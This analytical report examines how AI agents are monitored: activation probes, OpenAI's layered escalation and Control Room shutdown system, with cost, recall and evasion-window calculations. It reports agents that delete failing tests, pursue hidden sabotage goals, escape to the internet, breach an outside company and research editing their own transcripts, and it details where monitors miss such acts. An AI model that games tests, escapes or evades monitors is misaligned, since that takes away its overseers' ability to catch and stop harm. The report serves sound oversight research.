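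A probe's accuracy also depends on which runs are labeled as bad in its training data. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that could delete a failing test instead of repairing its code. If another test still failed, the trick did not work, and some training methods would label the run as harmless. Monitors trained only on successful tricks had an AUC of 13 to 65% at detecting attempts when the agent could edit the tests. Some did worse than guessing because they gave attempts lower suspicion scores than honest work. Training on all attempts raised the AUC to between 96 and 99.8%. Combined with simple features of the finished files, the probes reached 99.7% and added eight milliseconds. These runs had at most three turns of 600 tokens each.

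In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on longer agent tasks, with about 34 steps per run in one of two test collections. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model should have known was false. Then they instructed agents to pursue a hidden goal alongside the user's task. After each step they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

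The best probes reached an AUC of 98.7% and 98.0% in the two collections, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors. The difference was larger when both could flag only 1% of harmless steps. At that limit, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began. However, the text monitors did not receive the agents' reasoning and could have done better with it.

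A false-positive rate of 1% per step would still produce ten false alarms in a harmless session of 1,000 steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in practice, and in their longer runs they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to limit them. Their agents had been told to sabotage, so the results may not carry over to agents that misbehave without being told to.

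A probe with a high AUC can still miss every bad case when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. Gao tested a probe for predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool result. Its AUC was 92%, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of 38 bad cases. This can happen when a few harmless cases score very high. Suppose every bad case scores 8, while 92% of harmless cases score lower and 8% score higher. The AUC is 92%, but keeping false alarms to 5% requires a threshold above 8, which misses every bad case.

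False alarm rates can also change between test and use. In the same experiment, other monitors set for 10% false alarms produced about 19 to 20%. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms to 5%, with 95% confidence. By the same formula, keeping them to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, and for a monitor of long sessions each case is a whole session.

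It is also unclear whether probes can predict an action before the agent commits to it. Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods on three families of models in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* and reported negative results for all three. A probe may react to a tempting situation, such as a password left in a file, whether or not the agent is about to use the password.

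The evidence on misbehaviour by the agent itself comes mostly from short runs, open models and staged sabotage. It supports using a probe to choose which steps a stronger monitor reads, as in the first stage of Anthropic's system, more strongly than stopping an agent based on a probe alone.

### The evasion window

A probe adds almost no delay because it scores each token as the model produces it, whereas two-second text checks add 33 minutes over the ten-hour session. The harness cannot run a command until the model has finished writing it, so the system can hold a suspicious command before it takes effect. According to *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), probes can often detect reward hacking while the visible text still looks harmless. The follow-up questions in *Telling FIBS* would add a short calculation to each step.

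A probe only catches behaviour that it has learned to recognize. A probe trained to detect lies may miss an agent that deletes a shared folder because it sincerely believes the user wanted it gone. Anthropic's incident log contains mistakes of this kind. One remedy is to run many probes. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* proposes 18 signs of misconduct, each with its own detector. But if each of 18 probes wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 17% of those steps.

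A probe also produces scores without explanations. It can mark the highest-scoring tokens, but a person or a language model still has to read the passage to find out what the agent did.

Only someone who runs a model can read its activations. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI can probe their own models, and anyone can probe an open model on their own computers. Customers who use a closed model over the internet receive only its text. They could feed that text to an open model and probe that model's activations, but they would have to pay to run it on the whole transcript, and the probe would measure how the open model represents the agent's work, not the agent's own internal activity.

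## Escalation in layers: OpenAI's internal monitoring

A probe marks suspicious tokens without explaining them, so a stronger monitor or a person has to follow up its alarms. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built an internal monitoring system that follows up alarms in layers, so that only a few cases reach the most expensive checks. OpenAI announced the system on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and described the layers on October 29 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

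OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or evaluations. For Astra, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, OpenAI requires it whenever the model uses tools. The requirement doesn't cover weaker models, although they can cause problems too. The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

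### From probes to people

Activation probes form Layer 0 and score every token the model writes. Layer 1 is a language model that reviews whatever the probes flag and a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Cases that still look suspicious go to an investigating agent in Layer 2, then to a wider automated investigation in Layer 3, and finally to people. The automated investigators examine the agent's tool calls, its reasoning where available, and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

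An agent in a cybersecurity test might search a server for passwords. The probes may flag this because it resembles an attack, even though the test may require it. A reviewer that has the task's instructions can clear many of these cases by checking whether the server belongs to the test. If the instructions don't make this clear, an investigating agent can look for more evidence, such as what the agent did with the passwords. A wider investigation would help most when several agents act together. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages in July, and a monitor that read a single transcript would have seen only one agent's part of the exchange.

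### What the layers cost

Let cᵢ be the cost of examining one step at layer i, and pᵢ the share of steps that reach that layer. Every step reaches the probes, so the average cost of monitoring a step is

C = c₀ + p₁·c₁ + p₂·c₂ + p₃·c₃.

Dividing C by the agent's own cost per step gives the overhead. If the probes flag a share q of the steps, the reviewer checks those and 5% of the rest:

p₁ = q + 0.05·(1 − q).

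Almost all activity is harmless, so harmless steps account for almost all of the cost. Suppose the ten-hour session consists of 1,000 harmless steps, the probes flag 5% of them, and the reviewer and the investigating agent each pass on 5% of what they receive. A reviewer on Fable 5.2 that reads each step together with the ten before it, reasons for 500 tokens and gives a short verdict costs about $0.20 per check. Assume $1 for each investigation by the agent and $20 for each wider one, which is about the price of reading the whole session once:

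| Layer | Steps that reach it | Cost per step | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 1,000 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Reviewer | 97.5 | $0.20 | $19.50 |
| Investigating agent | 4.9 | $1 | $4.90 |
| Wider investigation | 0.24 | $20 | $4.90 |

The total is about $29, or 24% of the agent's $123 cost. OpenAI estimates that its own system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. The example would also come to 20% if the probes flagged about 3.4% of steps instead of 5%, but the example's flag rates are invented, and prices are only a rough guide to compute.

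OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. Based on the formula, one reason is probably that harmless work resembling an attack, such as a cybersecurity test, makes the probes flag more steps, which increases the work for every later layer.

In the example, the random sample accounts for nearly half of the cost. Without it, the reviewer would check 50 steps instead of 97.5, and the overhead would fall from 24% to 12%.

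Escalation also saves less reading than expected from the flag rate. The reviewer checks fewer than a tenth of the steps, but for each check it reads the flagged step and the ten before it. In total it reads 2.1 million tokens, slightly more than the entire session. With 50 earlier steps instead of ten, it would read almost ten million. Caching would lower the cost, and so would grouping neighbouring flags into one check.

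Having Fable read every step once and give short verdicts would cost about the same as the layered system, at 17% of the agent's bill. The layered system instead uses the budget to examine suspicious steps more closely, while most other steps get only a probe's score. That is a good use of the money if the probes rarely miss anything important, so the operator needs to know how often they do.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored work used a quarter of OpenAI's inference compute, for example, the monitoring would add 5% to the total.

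### Recall through the layers

A bad step has to get through every layer before a person hears of it. If the probes catch a share r₀ of the bad steps and the reviewer recognizes a share r₁ of those it reads, the two layers together catch

r₀·r₁ + (1 − r₀)·0.05·r₁.

The second term is the random sample's contribution. With r₀ at 90% and r₁ at 80%, the first term is 72% and the second is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.4%. In the example, the sample nearly doubles the cost and raises recall from 72% to 72.4%.

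Out of 1,000 bad steps, the reviewer catches 724, reads but dismisses 181, and never receives the other 95. Most of the misses are therefore the reviewer's errors. Raising the reviewer's recall from 80% to 90% would add nine percentage points to overall recall, while raising the probes' recall from 90% to 95% would add about four. Doubling the random sample would add 0.4 points. Even if the reviewer read every step, overall recall could not exceed the reviewer's 80%.

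The later layers also miss some cases. If the investigating agent and the wider investigation each wrongly clear 5% of the real cases they receive, 653 of the 1,000 bad steps reach a person.

The sample works better against misbehaviour that continues over many steps. If the probes miss all 14 steps of a bad sequence, a 5% sample of steps has a 44% chance of leading the reviewer to at least one of them. If the probes entirely miss a tenth of such sequences, the sample adds 4.4 percentage points to the detection rate instead of 0.4. These figures assume that OpenAI samples individual steps, not whole sessions.

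### Measuring what the probes miss

The sample is more useful as a measurement. Without it, the reviewer would read only what the probes flagged, so any kind of misconduct that the probes never flag would be missing from all the operator's statistics.

Suppose a million steps contain 1,000 bad ones. The probes miss 100 of them, the sample includes about five of those, and the reviewer recognizes four. The operator doesn't know that there were 100, but can work backwards from the four. Each case in a 5% sample stands for 20, and the reviewer finds only 80% of the cases it reads, so the estimate is

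4 × 20 / 0.8 = 100 missed steps.

Four cases give only a rough estimate. The true number could plausibly be between about 30 and 260, which would put the probes' recall between 78% and 97%. With 25 times as much activity and 100 such cases, the range would narrow to 88–92%.

Someone also has to confirm the flagged cases before counting them. The sample contains about 47,000 harmless steps, and a reviewer that wrongly flags 5% of them raises nearly 2,400 false alarms alongside the four real cases. The later layers can clear most of these. Misconduct subtle enough to escape the probes may also be harder for the reviewer to recognize. If it caught only 40% of such cases, the same four would imply 200 missed steps.

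OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of training and internal deployment as a way to measure alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that documentation relies on monitoring, it should include an estimate of what the monitoring misses.

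### Tests on recorded incidents

OpenAI tests the system on recorded activity from known incidents and on simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams look for weaknesses. According to press coverage of the October publication, the monitors flagged 79.6% of the known incidents as urgent and about 90% at lower alarm thresholds.

The difference of roughly ten percentage points consists of incidents that the system detected but did not treat as urgent, so staff might not look at them until later. Such a delay could matter a great deal if the agent is still running, though it matters little for explaining an incident afterwards.

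The same coverage gives results for three models in the role of reviewer, all with a prompt that OpenAI had tuned for Sol. The last column multiplies each result by 90%, the recall assumed for the probes above:

| Reviewer | Incidents flagged as urgent | Combined recall with the assumed probes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.6% | 72% |

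With Luna as the reviewer, the system would catch about a quarter as many incidents as with Sol, however good the layers above it were. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since Luna and Terra might do better with prompts written for them, but it still suggests that a reviewer shouldn't be chosen by price alone.

All of these results depend on which incidents OpenAI had on record. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing, and they may be the hardest to detect. Simulated attacks can cover situations that have not yet occurred, but only those that the testers think of. Audits of current traffic are the best way to find unexpected problems, but misconduct is rare in ordinary traffic, so audits require a lot of reading to find each case.

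Newer models may also be harder to monitor than those in the recorded incidents. OpenAI has acknowledged that monitorability decreased with GPT-6 Astra. The investigating layers rely partly on the agent's written reasoning, and The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

James Henry, who develops activation probes, makes a related objection to relying on transcripts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). He points out that agents in the July incident had researched how to alter their own transcripts, so a monitor that reads only their text depends on material they were trying to edit. He recommends adding activation monitoring to the other layers rather than replacing them. OpenAI's system does start with activations, but a step that a probe correctly flags still goes no further if the reviewer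 believes a false explanation in the transcript.

### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI also ran the new monitoring on records of the July incident. According to press coverage, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached an outside company. The second figure is consistent with OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, quoted by Henry, which gives a lead of more than a day.

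The dates in that report suggest an even longer lead, since more than 76 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first taking data from Hugging Face. The 30 hours may be counted from a later escape or only up to an earlier intrusion. Either way, staff would have had at least a day to stop the runs.

Henry argues that the incident does not prove that monitoring fails, because this monitoring wasn't running. That is fair, but OpenAI designed the system after studying the incident, so the replay has the same weakness as the earlier test of its whole-session monitor. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI similarly says it believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident if it had applied them to the evaluation.

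A replay also can't show what staff would have done with the alert. After the June 27 alert, they let the run continue.

Under OpenAI's new rule, the system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the run could continue unless staff had a reason to stop it. The activity behind the June alert was real, so staff could not have dismissed it as a false alarm under the new rule.

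### From event to halt

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Once someone decides to stop the job, a system called Control Room halts the model's output within 35 seconds. If each stage takes as long as it is allowed to, an agent can take this many more steps:

| Stage | Longest time | Steps, at one every 36 seconds | Steps, at one every 6 seconds |
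|---|---|---|---|
| From surfacing to alert | 30 minutes | 50 | 300 |
| From alert to decision | 30 minutes | 50 | 300 |
| From decision to halt | 35 seconds | 1 | 6 |
| Total | about 61 minutes | 101 | 606 |

Timing starts when the monitoring surfaces the activity, which may be some time after the agent acted. If a harmful pattern becomes recognizable only after 50 steps, the total rises from 101 steps to 151. The 30 minutes before the alert are a target, and the alert can come earlier or later.

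An incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run reached the public internet, shows how much the later stages matter. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first successfully contacted an outside system, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

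The agent therefore had about 162 minutes, or 270 steps at one step every 36 seconds. Detection took 12 of those minutes, so instant detection would have prevented only 20 steps. A working automatic stop would have prevented almost all the rest. Afterwards, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved.

### How Control Room stops a job

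OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluations and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, explains how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't.

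The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and ultimately wants jobs to stop immediately. An agent that takes a step every 36 seconds can take about one more step during the current delay, so a faster switch would save little time compared with the hour that may pass before anyone uses it.

Control Room also stops jobs if it breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with. The software then refuses all requests until the service returns. This prevents an agent from keeping itself running by disabling Control Room, but it also means an ordinary fault can interrupt harmless research. According to 凤凰网, this arrangement covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

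Blocking the agent's further output prevents it from choosing new actions, but may not end a program it has already started, such as a script that copies files overnight. Staff may also have to shut down the agent's computing environment, and they still have to repair whatever the agent changed before the halt.

### When the system pauses a job by itself

凤凰网 reports that the monitors can either raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the level of risk. With a direct pause, the system doesn't have to page anyone or wait 30 minutes for human review. If the automated layers took five minutes to reach a verdict, the job would stop within about five and a half minutes of the first concern, after about nine steps instead of 101.

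Pausing the agent also interrupts harmless work, and how often this happens depends on which layer can order a pause. In the cost example, the reviewer escalates 4.9 harmless steps per session. If each of these triggered a pause, a harmless ten-hour session would stop about five times. If only the investigating agent could order a pause, there would be about one stop every four sessions. If a pause also required confirmation from the wider investigation, and that investigation also cleared 95% of the harmless steps it received, the rate would fall to about one stop every 80 sessions. But each additional layer takes time to decide, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

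Even at the lowest of these rates, an operator running 10,000 such sessions a day would page its staff about 120 times a day for false alarms, each with a 30-minute deadline. If one person spent the full 30 minutes on each page, the reviews would take 60 hours of staff time a day, and more if several teams responded. Under that pressure, staff might start to dismiss alarms too quickly, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests.

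Automatic pausing therefore makes sense when a few more steps could cause serious damage and a false alarm would disrupt little. One example is an evaluation that appears to have left its test environment, since OpenAI can run it again later, whereas a customer's unfinished project is harder to interrupt.

OpenAI nonetheless uses automatic stops for customers of Astra. It says classifiers check the released model's reasoning and actions and stop potentially unauthorized activity. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may get a request to review the action before the work continues. When a company's own software calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the system may wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

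### The evasion window

For an action that the system catches, the evasion window is the time before monitoring flags it, plus up to about 61 minutes if people make the decision. OpenAI's August announcement does not say how long flagging typically takes, how often staff receive false alarms, or how the 20% overhead divides among the layers. In the July replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape, so a decision that took the full half hour would have stopped the agents roughly an hour after they got out.

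If the system misses an action, the window never closes unless someone finds the action another way. In the recall example, the system misses 27.6% of the bad steps even if the later layers make no errors. For runs that the monitoring requirement doesn't cover, the window is as long as the run.

An hour is short compared with the eleven and a half days that passed in July. A response within an hour can interrupt an attack that unfolds over days, but it comes too late to stop a single command that deletes a database. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore places monitoring alongside model alignment, sandboxing and safeguards that block actions. To prevent the deletion, an operator has to deny the agent access to the database or make the agent wait for approval before running the command.
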